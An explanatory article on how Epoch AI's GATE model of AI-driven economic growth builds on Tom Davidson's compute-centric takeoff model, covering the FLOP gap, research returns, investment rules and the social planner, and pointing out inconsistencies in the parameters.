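# Epoch AI's GATE model and its debt to Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff

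## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

The Full Takeoff Model (FTM) and GATE are computer simulations of how AI could take over human work and how the economy would change as it did. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the FTM in 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, wrote the code and ran the simulations, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. In March 2025 Epoch released its own model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), with a technical paper, *GATE* (2025). GATE keeps Davidson's link between computing power and the share of tasks AI can do. But it uses an optimising planner to choose the level of AI spending, whereas Davidson fixed the growth rates of that spending in advance.

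Both models address the questions in Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*: whether AI will speed up economic growth, how much investment it will attract and when, and how fast automation will change labour markets. Davidson focused on the speed of "takeoff", by which he meant roughly the calendar time between AI capable enough to have a massive economic impact and AI that is completely transformative.

### Biological anchors

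The FTM grew out of a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, on "biological anchors". Cotra wanted to forecast when someone would train transformative AI, meaning AI that raises the rate of economic growth about tenfold. She used trends in machine learning and analogies with biological systems to put a probability distribution on the number of FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) that such training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms lower that number each year, while better chips and bigger budgets raise the number of FLOP that a developer can afford. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer can afford the FLOP required.

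In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson recounts Cotra's best guess that algorithmic efficiency, computing power per dollar and spending on training each double every two to three years. Once spending on a single training run reaches 1% of US GDP, its growth slows to 3% a year.

Davidson made two major changes, which he describes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a January 2023 post that accompanied the draft report. In his model, chips and algorithms improve in response to research spending instead of on a fixed schedule. AI also does part of the world's work, including part of the research that produces better AI, before it reaches full human ability.

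### What the model measures

The central quantity is effective compute, which Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines as physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms in 2025 get ten times as much out of each operation as those of 2020 did, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. For the largest training run in the world at a given time:

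effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. The AGI training requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their workflows to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson's median estimate is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times Cotra's median for transformative AI, because he considers AGI the harder target.

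The FLOP gap is the ratio between the AGI training requirement and the smaller amount of effective compute that would produce AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks readily. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, so "20% of tasks" means a fifth of cognitive work by value. His best guess for the gap is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten), with anything from 1 to 8 plausible.

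The evidence for that figure is thin and conflicting. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took roughly 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from a fifth of tasks to all of them, which suggests a gap of about 5 OOMs. A comparison with human brains suggests a narrower one. A 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points, so a tenfold larger one, extrapolating far beyond the data, would add more than 100. A tenfold larger AI model needs about a hundredfold more training compute, or 2 OOMs. But this treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI can be superhuman at some tasks while remaining hopeless at others, which widens the gap. On the other hand, automating a fifth of somebody's job is awkward in practice, and the gap shrinks if firms get little use out of AI until it can do nearly the whole job.

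Davidson's main measure of takeoff duration is the number of years from when AI could readily *automate* 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. AI can automate a task only if it can perform the task and there is enough runtime compute (computation for running trained systems) to replace everyone who does it. Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few one-off successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could be enough to reach a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

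### One step of the simulation

Each time step begins with the effective compute of the largest training run so far. In the best-guess scenario, a run of 10³² effective FLOP yields AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and a run of 10³⁶ yields AI that can do all of them. Davidson interpolates between these two points.

This level of automation enters three production functions: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute into an output, as Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains. World output and how it is divided determine how much capital and compute are available in the next step. Hardware research increases the FLOP that a dollar buys, and software research makes algorithms more efficient. The model uses the new values to compute a new largest training run, which automates more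 tasks, and the cycle repeats. Labour and total factor productivity (output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital) are outside this loop. They follow paths fixed in advance, which together give growth of about 3% a year before AI has any effect. Davidson modelled AI speeding up research on chips and AI algorithms, but not research in general.

The production functions have a "constant elasticity of substitution", in which a single parameter sets how far plenty in one task can make up for scarcity in another. Davidson chose a value that makes tasks complements, so the tasks AI cannot yet do limit total output. If AI takes over half of all tasks, and capital is ignored for simplicity, workers move to the other half and each remaining task gets twice the labour. Total output then doubles, as long as AI matches the old output per worker on its own tasks. AI can go far beyond the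 old output on its half, but the human half becomes the bottleneck. At Davidson's best-guess setting, even unlimited AI labour adds only another factor of four. In general, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and at most 1/(1 − *x*)³. For 20% of tasks that is a factor of 1.25 to about 2, and for 75% a factor of 4 to 64.

Capital is a further limit, since neither people nor AI can do the tasks that machines and equipment do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI without additional capital would raise GDP about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the scarce equipment is the stock of chips for running experiments.

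Davidson modeled technological progress using semi-endogenous growth theory, in which research improves technology but each further advance is harder to find. Every doubling of cumulative research input doubles efficiency *r* times. For hardware, data on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022 give an *r* of about 5.2, which falls in the model as chips approach physical limits. For software, Davidson started from an image recognition benchmark, where efficiency had grown at 52% a year and research input at about 20%, for an *r* of roughly 2.5. He then halved it to 1.25, following Cotra's reasoning that researchers get unusually quick feedback on such benchmarks and would progress more slowly on something nobody had done before.

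The value of *r* for software matters most once AI does the research. If 1,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human, take a year to double all the software research ever done, software becomes 2ʳ times as efficient, and the same chips can run 2ʳ times as many researchers. The next doubling takes twice the work. If *r* is above 1, the workforce has more than doubled, so the second doubling takes less time than the first, and progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress slows. Davidson's value of 1.25 is slightly above the threshold, and he expected *r* to fall as research went on.

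### The rules for investment

Davidson believed that AI well short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy, at a time when AI investment ran to tens of billions. He therefore assumed a moment at which companies and governments "wake up" to AI's potential and start to expand as fast as they can. In the model it comes when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. From then on these rules apply, with all rates continuously compounded:

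- World spending on computation grows at 22% a year, doubling about every three years, until it reaches 10% of gross world product (GWP).
- The share of the world's computation that goes into the largest training run grows at about 75% a year, up to a ceiling of about 10%. With the first ceiling, this limits a single run to about 1% of GWP.
- Human labour and capital in hardware research grow at 17% a year, against about 4% before. The ceiling is 3% of GWP in the full report and 1% in Davidson's summary.
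- Human labour in software research grows at 25% a year, against about 20% before.
- The share of computation that runs AI systems on software research climbs quickly to about 20%.

Davidson gives inconsistent figures for the second rule: 72% in the summary, 75% in the full report's totals, and 110%, or a factor of ten every two years, in the passage that derives the rate. Before the wake-up, training runs take a growing share of the world's chips until 2030 and then grow at the same rate as total computation.

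The rates come from loose historical parallels. Davidson reached the 22% by averaging estimates based on the revenue growth of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the expansion of munitions output in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory. He based the 17% on American defence research, which grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and on research budgets at fast-growing chip firms. He called the numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

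Economic growth feeds into spending on training only mechanically. If AI lifts GDP growth from 3% to 7%, growth in spending on the largest training run also rises by four percentage points. Hardware responds slowly because its progress depends on *cumulative* research spending. When annual research spending suddenly accelerates to 17% growth, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach even 10% growth. Davidson worried that this made the model too conservative, since a real wake-up might bring a one-off jump in spending as well as a faster trend.

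### From eight years to three

Davidson reaches his central estimate in stages, starting with a simple hand calculation. He assumes at first that nobody uses the new AI systems, so only human investment drives progress. After the wake-up, effective compute in the largest run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year, then by about 0.4 once that run has its full share of the world's chips. The rising share covers one of the four OOMs in the gap. More chips, better chips and better algorithms must supply the other three at 0.4 a year, which takes seven and a half years. Davidson rounds this to 8 years, or an average of 0.5 OOMs a year.

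With AI automation switched off, the full simulation gives about 12 years, because it includes frictions that the hand calculation ignores. New chip designs take time to reach production. Each year's chips only add to the existing stock. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's effort, so doubling their number less than doubles progress.

Including automation in the model cuts the time by a factor of about 2.5, to roughly 5 years. AI then does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms, and it also enlarges the economy that funds training runs. Both effects strengthen as the gap closes.

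In the last stage, Epoch replaced single best guesses with ranges, running 10,000 simulations that drew each parameter from between a conservative and an aggressive value. Some draws made AGI fairly easy to train and the gap wide, which implied that AI should already have been automating a noticeable part of the economy. Because it was not, those cases were redrawn, which lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and the median takeoff to about 4 years. The simulations also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than the wider economy. If it is, AI has already taken over much of the research by the time it reaches 20% of ordinary tasks, and including this lowered the median takeoff to about 3 years.

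### The 2023 forecasts

The table gives takeoff durations in years, conditional on full automation by 2100. The middle column uses a median AGI training requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP because Davidson knew that some people thought 10³⁶ was far too high.

| Percentile | Main simulations | Lower training requirement | Davidson's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
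| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

Davidson gives 11 years, not 12.5, for the 90th percentile in the text of his summary. His own estimate is more spread out than the simulation results because he added some probability of a sudden jump in AI abilities, which would shorten takeoff, and of delays that the model leaves out.

The median year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, with a 10% chance of it happening before 2030 and at least a 10% chance of it happening after 2100. The model's website gives a slightly later median year, 2045, and a slightly longer median duration, 3.6 years, probably because the figures come from a different run. With the lower training requirement, the median year is 2034. Cotra's framework gave 2053 with the same distribution of training requirements as the main simulations. Davidson attributed the ten-year difference to larger training budgets,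 AI's help with its own development, and the option of running a weaker model for longer instead of training a stronger one.

These forecasts date from 2023 and rely on data in which the largest public training run, as of July 2022, was about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They depend most on the two inputs Davidson knew least about, the AGI training requirement and the FLOP gap. With the training requirement held fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and has more time to speed up research.

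### What Davidson left out

Davidson himself published a list of the model's limitations. The model assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods, and that later algorithms only reduce that amount. It leaves out training data and environments, so takeoff could be slower or faster than it predicts, depending on how fast developers can gather them. It also assumes that abilities improve smoothly with added compute, although Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a large discontinuity around the human level. He assumed that firms deploy AI as soon as it exists and that displaced workers move immediately to the remaining tasks. Both assumptions make AGI arrive earlier in the model, though he expected the delays to be short in AI research and chip production, which face fewer regulations and no wary customers. The model's outputs are economic, so it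 can estimate when GDP will grow at 30% but not when an AI will become superhuman at deception.

The last item on the list is the incentive to invest. Davidson called his treatment of the wake-up "hacky assumptions". No company in the FTM compares the cost of a larger training run with the revenue it might bring, and spending accelerates at 6% automation regardless of the return.

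## What GATE takes from Davidson: the link from compute to automated tasks

Epoch replaced Davidson's makeshift investment rules in GATE, but it kept many of the FTM's other ideas, and several of the same people worked on both models. Epoch coded the FTM and built the website where anyone can change its inputs. Davidson thanked Jaime Sevilla and Eduardo Infante Roldán of Epoch for this work, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu for feedback on his report. According to the credits in *GATE*, Erdil went on to start that project and write the early prototype, Besiroglu coordinated it, Sevilla contributed to the engineering and writing, and Roldán led the engineering. Davidson is not among the paper's authors or the people thanked for comments.

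### From compute to automated tasks

GATE's clearest debt to the FTM is the function that converts effective compute into a share of automated tasks. Epoch calls its approach "inspired by Davidson (2023)" and adopts the FLOP gap by name. The function has three stretches:

- Below a threshold, the share stays at 10%, however much compute developers add.
- Between the threshold and the AGI training requirement, the share rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points.
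- Above the requirement, the share is 100%.

On the middle stretch, with effective compute *C*, threshold *C*₀ and training requirement *T*:

share automated = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log *C* − log *C*₀) / (log *T* − log *C*₀)

The default values are in the documentation that Epoch AI published with the model. Full automation requires 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP. The largest training run at the start of 2025 is set at 5 × 10²⁵, an estimate for Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, which is 10.8 OOMs below the requirement. Users set the FLOP gap as a fraction of that distance, 0.55 by default. This makes the gap about 5.9 OOMs, so the share of tasks automated starts to rise at about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP. Each further OOM adds about 15 percentage points.

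GATE's starting share of 10% covers automation by computers in general, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1% limit in the FTM, where Davidson redrew any simulation in which AI could already automate more of the economy than that. The share can't be zero, because runtime compute would then have no economic value at the start of the simulation. Epoch took the share of world output that goes to computing, about 0.1% by the 2000s, and worked out what share of automated tasks would produce it in the model. Because the 10% was fitted in this way, it does not measure what AI could do in 2025.

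Epoch also estimated the gap differently from Davidson, who guessed its size directly by comparing language models with each other and brains with each other. Epoch guessed how much training compute AI would need to begin automating work, and took the gap to be the distance from there to the requirement. Several forecasts, including Davidson's, suggested that AI could automate a substantial share of work within a decade. At current rates, the largest training run would grow by about 5 orders of magnitude in that time, to roughly 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP, so Epoch put the start of automation there.

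Because users set the gap as a fraction, it widens as the requirement rises, from 4 orders of magnitude for a requirement of 10³³ to 8.4 for one of 10⁴¹. Davidson built a similar tendency into his simulations by correlating the two inputs.

### Running a weaker model for longer

A trained AI system can often do more if it runs for longer, for instance by generating many answers and picking the best. Epoch represents this by multiplying the size of the largest training run by a bonus:

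capability = training compute × (runtime multiplier)^(1/*m*)

At the default slope, *m* = 2, using 100 times as much runtime compute has the same effect as making the training run 10 times as large. The runtime multiplier can go up to 10⁵, so the gain is equivalent to at most 10²·⁵ times as much training compute, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. Epoch took both defaults from a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson.

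A training run of 10³¹ FLOP is just past the threshold, and without the bonus it would automate about 17% of tasks. The bonus raises its capability to 10³³·⁵, nearly halfway across the gap, and raises the share of tasks automated to about 54.5%. The table gives the same calculation for other training runs.

| Largest training run (effective FLOP) | Share of tasks, training alone | Share with maximum runtime compute |
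|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 10% | 10% |
| 10²⁹ | 10% | 24% |
| 10³¹ | 17% | 54.5% |
| 10³³ | 47% | 85% |
| 10³⁴ | 62% | 100% |

The extra tasks take a lot of compute to automate. GATE counts AI labour in "digital workers", each equivalent to one person working on a given task. If a task needs a larger training run than anyone has done, the compute per digital worker rises with the square of the shortfall. For the hardest tasks within reach of the 10³¹ run, the shortfall is a factor of 10²·⁵, so each worker needs 10⁵ times the minimum compute. Epoch estimates that 10²⁸ FLOP a year were available for running AI at the start of 2025. That would support about 1,200 such workers, compared with about 120 million if each needed only the minimum. The last column of the table therefore shows what AI could do with no limit on the compute used to run it, and the share worth automating may be much smaller.

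Davidson's report already included the idea of trading training compute for runtime compute. In his example, 100 times the thinking time makes up for a training run that is ten times too small, which is the same slope as in GATE. He argued that runtime compute would be plentiful, since by the time anyone trained AGI there would be enough to run about 10 trillion copies. He expected the trade to reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, possibly more, and GATE's 2.5 is within that range. Including the trade in the FTM moved the best-guess date for AGI about five years earlier.

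An earlier version of the FTM had the trade switched off. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft urged him to turn it on, because the results were so sensitive to it and developers would surely make the trade in practice. GATE's standard model includes the trade.

### A wider gap and a different base year

GATE's gap of 5.9 OOMs is wider than Davidson's 4, but Davidson measured from 20% of tasks, while GATE's function rises from 10%. Measured from 20%, GATE's gap is about 5.3 OOMs. Epoch is inconsistent about the starting point, because its formula for the gap fraction uses the compute needed for 20% automation but the function applies the result from 10%.

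GATE also includes physical tasks, whereas Davidson counted only cognitive ones. He defined these broadly. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, a plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the problem, choosing a plan and deciding on each movement. Adding physical tasks could justify a wider gap, because the hardest of them may be harder for AI than any cognitive task. But Epoch did not derive its wider gap that way, and it left out bottlenecks specific to physical tasks, such as the need for robots.

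The reviewer had a different reason for expecting a wider gap. Some of Davidson's evidence was about how quickly AI improves within a single field, such as the board game Go. The reviewer argued that this is weak evidence of the distance between the easiest and hardest jobs in the economy. Several of the other comparisons gave only lower bounds, and the reviewer thought Davidson should have taken the largest of them instead of averaging. GATE's default is closer to what the reviewer wanted, but Epoch based it on a guess about the next decade, which does not answer the criticism.

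GATE's training requirement is 10³⁶·⁵, only half an order of magnitude above Davidson's 10³⁶ for cognitive tasks, so including physical tasks barely affects it. Epoch describes its figure as a rough central estimate from Cotra's report on biological anchors, but does not explain why it is higher than Davidson's, which was already ten times Cotra's median for transformative AI.

The units also don't match. Cotra and Davidson stated their requirements in FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Epoch sets software efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025, so an effective FLOP in GATE is a FLOP with 2025 algorithms, which accomplishes more. The same requirement should therefore be a smaller number in GATE. Epoch assumes that algorithms double in efficiency about every 16 months, or improve about 13-fold in five years, which would lower 10³⁶·⁵ to roughly 10³⁵·⁴.

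Epoch doesn't mention this correction where it explains the figure. If Epoch didn't make it, GATE puts full automation about one OOM further away than Cotra's estimate implies. The size of the error depends on how fast algorithms actually improved. If their efficiency doubled every eight months, the error would be more than two OOMs.

### Progress in hardware and software

Both models use semi-endogenous growth theory to predict how research improves chips and algorithms. In GATE, hardware efficiency *H* grows at the rate

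growth rate of *H* = *θ* × *H*^(−*φ*) × *I*^*λ*

where *I* is annual spending on hardware research. The exponent *φ* sets how much harder progress becomes as chips improve, and *λ* sets how much a rise in spending speeds up research. If *λ* is below 1, doubling the spending less than doubles the rate of progress. The constant *θ* matches the equation to the growth rate observed today. Software has an equation of the same form.

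Epoch credits this law to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, but the law is closely related to Davidson's version. Rearranging GATE's equation shows that *H*^*φ* grows in proportion to the running total of *I*^*λ*. If *λ* is 1, this is Davidson's rule that each doubling of cumulative research doubles efficiency *r* times, with *r* equal to 1/*φ*. More generally, the returns to research are *λ*/*φ*.

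In GATE, chips and algorithms also improve more slowly as they near a ceiling. Once either has covered half the distance to its ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude, it improves at half the rate it otherwise would.

Epoch credits Davidson with three inputs to these equations. The first is his estimate of 5.2 for the returns to hardware research.

GATE also takes Davidson's method for finding the hardware ceiling. The method multiplies the most operations a chip could perform per joule by the number of joules a dollar could buy, then divides the result by the chip's lifetime in years. Epoch assumes 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour and a ten-year life. The ceiling comes to about 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar, 100,000 times the 2025 level. However, Epoch mistakenly uses the chip's efficiency for 4-bit numbers, after calculating that its efficiency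 for 16-bit numbers is about 17 times lower.

The last input GATE takes from Davidson is one of its three arguments about the software ceiling, the limit on how much algorithms can improve. Davidson compared the 10³⁶ FLOP needed to train AGI with the roughly 10²⁴ that a human brain performs in its first 30 years, which suggests that algorithms could improve by 12 orders of magnitude. Epoch treats this as a rough upper limit and uses 4 orders of magnitude by default. The default matches Epoch's argument from recent trends, which is that algorithms have improved by about 4 orders of magnitude since 2014 and could plausibly do so again.

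GATE uses the same value for returns to software research as Davidson's model, 1.25. Epoch attributes this value to Erdil and colleagues (2024), who studied fields such as computer vision and computer chess.

#### Conflicting values for the returns

The documentation lists returns of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, but the exponents in the paper's appendix give much lower returns. There, *λ* is 0.14 for both, while *φ* is 0.0769 for hardware and 0.32 for software, so the returns (*λ*/*φ*) are 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software.

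The mismatch arises because Epoch lowered *λ* without recalculating *φ*. It began with a *λ* of 0.4, based on the labour of people who improve the chess program Stockfish, and divided it by the returns to find *φ*. It then cut *λ* to 0.14 because some extra research money only bids up prices. To preserve returns of 5.2 and 1.25, *φ* would have to be about 0.027 for hardware and 0.112 for software. The lower ratios might make sense as returns to money instead of labour, but for hardware, Epoch notes that Davidson's 5.2 already compares progress with research inputs in real dollars.

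The choice makes a large difference. If spending on hardware research grew by 10% a year and the ceiling were far away, hardware efficiency would eventually grow by 52% a year with returns of 5.2, but by only 18% with returns of 1.8.

For software, the two values fall on opposite sides of 1, the threshold between slowing and accelerating progress. Suppose spending on software research rises in proportion to software efficiency *S*, because better AI enlarges the economy that pays for it. Then the growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*^(*λ* − *φ*). Each tenfold gain in *S* cuts that rate by about a third with the appendix's exponents, but raises it by about 7% with returns of 1.25.

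GATE's software ceiling more than cancels that 7%, because the first tenfold gain uses up one of the four available orders of magnitude, which by itself reduces growth by a quarter. So at the default settings, software feedback alone does not produce accelerating progress under either set of exponents, and progress slows much faster under the appendix's exponents. Hardware returns are above 1 in both versions, so a feedback loop that includes both chips and algorithms can still accelerate if the ceilings are ignored.

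Both models also multiply physical computation by a single number for software efficiency, as if a better algorithm helped equally at every scale. The reviewer criticised this simplification in Davidson's draft. The reviewer compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older type of network, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. If that trend held from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, a fixed multiplier would understate the gain from this one change about 150-fold. Epoch acknowledges in the paper's appendix that algorithmic gains vary with scale, but keeps the single multiplier as a useful approximation.

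### Is GATE an extension of Davidson's model?

"Extension" fits GATE's automation function, but not the whole model. Erdil wrote a new prototype, and GATE's economic core is a standard macroeconomic model of saving and investment. Epoch presents GATE as the first model to combine a compute-based account of AI development, a framework for automation, and semi-endogenous growth with adjustment costs and investment decided inside the model. The FTM already had the first two and semi-endogenous growth, so the new part of the combination is the treatment of investment.

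Davidson's model already included effective compute, research that improves chips and algorithms, and the tradeoff between using compute to train AI and using it to run AI. Epoch calls the AI development module, which turns investment into effective compute, perhaps GATE's most novel contribution to research on the economics of AI. That may be true for economists who had not seen Davidson's work.

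GATE also owes much to Davidson for the inputs that most affect its results. In Epoch's experience, these are the AGI training requirement, the FLOP gap fraction, and the returns to hardware and software research. The training requirement comes from Cotra, whose framework Davidson had extended. The hardware returns and the idea of the FLOP gap come from Davidson himself. Because GATE is a new model that still draws heavily on Davidson's, "successor" describes it better than "extension".

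## What GATE changes: investment and economic feedback

GATE replaces Davidson's fixed rules for AI spending with a social planner, an imagined decision-maker that runs the whole world economy and tries to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner has perfect foresight, so in GATE's standard version it knows in 2025 how much compute each task will take to automate, how quickly research will improve chips and algorithms, and that AI will eventually do all the work.

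### The planner's problem

Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital (such as buildings and machinery), AI chips, hardware research and software research. It also divides the available compute between training AI and running it, and assigns people and AI systems to tasks. A dollar spent on chips in 2025 can't be consumed that year, and it pays off only if the chips, or the AI trained on them, raise output later.

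The planner picks the path with the highest total welfare, which *GATE* defines as

welfare = ∫ e^(−(*β* − *g*)*t*) × *u*(*c*(*t*)) d*t*, where *u*(*c*) = (*c*^(1−*η*) − 1) / (1 − *η*)

The planner converts each year's consumption per person, *c*, into utility, gives later years less weight, and adds up the results. The discount rate *β* is 5% a year by default. Population growth *g*, at 0.25%, offsets a little of this discount because more people will be alive to benefit. Utility ten years from now counts for about 62% as much as utility today. The parameter *η* sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 37% as much to someone who consumes twice as much. A planner who expects AI to make everyone rich therefore has some reason to consume more now and invest less.

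The 5% discount rate is probably too high for this formula. Epoch took it from studies that recommend social discount rates of 3% to 7%, which usually include an allowance for future people being richer. The formula already includes that allowance through *η*. A lower rate would make the planner more patient and raise early investment.

The equations are too complicated to solve by algebra, so Epoch uses gradient descent, a method of improving a guess in small steps. Five numbers describe the planner's decisions in each year. Four set the division of output, since the fifth share is whatever remains, and one sets the division of compute. The program starts with a guess for every year, simulates the economy and adds up the welfare. It then calculates how a small change in each number would affect the total, adjusts all the numbers to raise it, and repeats until the improvements become negligible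 or it reaches a limit on the number of steps. The simulation runs for 160 years, which makes 800 numbers to adjust. Near the end the planner has little left to invest for, and Epoch reports only the first 80 years.

Gradient descent can get stuck on a plan that no small change improves, even if a very different plan would be better. As a check, Epoch also solves a simpler problem in which the planner makes one set of decisions for each phase of automation. If the simpler plan produces more welfare, the main solution must be wrong. Epoch still warns in its documentation that results become unreliable for some parameter values.

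Epoch used a planner to avoid making assumptions about how AI companies compete. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub called this a reasonable place to start. He noted that, with sufficiently complete markets, competition would lead to the same outcome as a planner, except where research benefits people who do not pay for it. But this leaves GATE with no wages, prices or interest rates to compare with real ones, and no companies that might race each other or hold back a product.

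### The cost of building chips quickly

A planner who could buy any number of chips at today's price would expand computing capacity enormously in the first year. GATE discourages this with adjustment costs, which stand for shortages of factories, specialised equipment and materials. If *x* is the capacity added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, GATE's formula implies

cost ÷ list price = ((1 + *ax*)^*χ* − 1) / (*χax*)

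The timescale *a* is 2 years by default, and the exponent *χ* is 4. Adding capacity equal to the whole existing stock in one year (*x* = 1) therefore costs (3⁴ − 1)/8, or 10 times the list price. About 30% of the stock wears out each year, and replacing just that 30% costs about 2.3 times its list price.

| Capacity added in a year | Net change in stock | Cost relative to list price |
|---|---|---|
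| 10% | −20% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 0 | 2.3 |
| 50% | +20% | 3.8 |
| 100% | +70% | 10 |
| 200% | +170% | 39 |

These are averages over all the chips bought in the year. When the planner adds 100%, the last chip costs 27 times its list price.

Some evidence supports the timescale. A study of 635 chip factories begun between 1990 and 2020 found that they took 1.6 to 2.2 years to start production, depending on the region. The exponent is closer to a guess. Epoch used an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital, which is standard in economics, and assumed that costs for chips rise much more steeply. If the exponent for chips were also 2, adding the equivalent of the whole existing stock in a year would cost twice the list price instead of ten times.

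Epoch's documentation overstates the adjustment costs for ordinary capital. In its example, investment in one year equals the whole capital stock, the timescale is one year, and around 70% of the money is lost to adjustment costs. Under GATE's formula, only about 27% is lost and the other 73% becomes new capital.

Unlike investors in the FTM, GATE's planner can go faster at any time by paying more. Because rushing is expensive, a planner who will need many chips later has a reason to start early and spread out the work. Hardware progress is a reason to wait, since better designs improve only the chips the planner has yet to buy, while better software makes every installed chip more useful. Golub praised this distinction and knew of no earlier economic model that had made it.

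### From automation to output

GATE's production function combines labour and capital:

output = *A* × *T*^0.65 × *K*^0.35

*K* is ordinary capital, *A* is total factor productivity (TFP) and *T* is a combined measure of the work done on all tasks. The exponent on capital, 0.35, is a typical estimate of capital's share of income. Users can add a fixed resource such as land, but the default leaves it out. The labour measure is

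*T* = (average of *Tᵢ*^*ρ* over all tasks)^(1/*ρ*)

where *Tᵢ* is the number of people and digital workers on task *i*. The substitution parameter *ρ* is −0.65. Because it is negative, the tasks with the fewest workers hold back the total.

Suppose AI automates half of all tasks and there are unlimited digital workers, while the capital stock stays fixed. A huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so the automated half drops out of the average. If the displaced workers move to the other tasks, each of those has twice as many people as before:

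*T* = (0.5 × 2^(−0.65))^(−1/0.65) ≈ 5.8 times its old value

output = 5.8^0.65 ≈ 3.1 times its old value

If people cannot change tasks, *T* rises only 2.9 times and output doubles. GATE can model both cases and by default lets workers move freely between tasks. Epoch considers neither case realistic, because workers need time to retrain and find jobs. The same calculation for other levels of automation shows how much this assumption matters.

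| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers move | Output if workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4× | 1.25× |
| 50% | 3.1× | 2× |
| 75% | 9.8× | 4× |
| 90% | 45× | 10× |

The planner would invest some of the extra output in capital, so capital would not stay fixed for long. If it eventually grew in proportion to output, automating half of all tasks would multiply output by 5.8 instead of 3.1. The bottlenecks in GATE are somewhat tighter than in the FTM, where the equivalent figure, ignoring capital, is 8.

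Epoch chose −0.65 by averaging the two ends of a published range. The range describes substitution in the economy as a whole, which may differ from substitution between tasks. Golub objected instead that *ρ* never changes. AI systems that begin by doing routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them, and Golub thought that allowing for such changes could significantly alter GATE's predictions. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), both members of the GATE team, report that much tighter bottlenecks typically do not prevent a large acceleration in growth. This makes the exact value of *ρ* less worrying, but does not show what happens if *ρ* changes over time.

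Higher output gives the planner more to spend on chips and research, which increases effective compute. Larger training runs then automate more tasks, and more runtime compute supports more digital workers, which raises output further. Early on, the tasks that only people can do limit this process, and doubling the capital stock alone raises output by just 27%. Once AI can do every task, the planner can expand the workforce by building chips. Doubling both capital and digital workers then doubles output, so growth no longer has to slow as capital accumulates.

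Epoch calls this "labor accumulation". Golub disliked the term because chips and algorithms are what accumulate, while a digital worker is a running program that someone can switch on or off. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who also reviewed the paper for Epoch, thought GATE represented the reinvestment of AI revenue in chip factories better than earlier takeoff models had.

### Research without AI researchers

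Total factor productivity is constant in GATE, unlike in the FTM. Nobody in the simulated economy discovers a better medicine or a better way to run a factory, so output grows only through more capital and more labour, human or digital. Without AI, economic growth would eventually fall to the population growth rate of 0.25%.

Epoch acknowledges that GATE's growth estimates may be too low because the model leaves out AI's effect on general research, and that this effect is one of the questions that most interest economists. But including it would often produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and output approaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch compares a household's lifetime welfare along different paths, a method that works badly when consumption is unlimited. In reality, shortages of energy and materials and the difficulty of getting rid of heat would stop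 such growth, but Epoch would have had to add those limits to the model.

This reasoning does not explain how GATE treats research on AI itself. GATE already caps the efficiency of chips and algorithms, so neither could improve without limit even if AI did all the research. But AI never replaces researchers in the model. GATE measures research input in dollars, and automation helps only by growing the economy that funds the research. The effect is modest because *λ*, the exponent on research spending, is 0.14. Doubling the budget speeds up progress by about 10%, and multiplying it by ten speeds it up by 38%.

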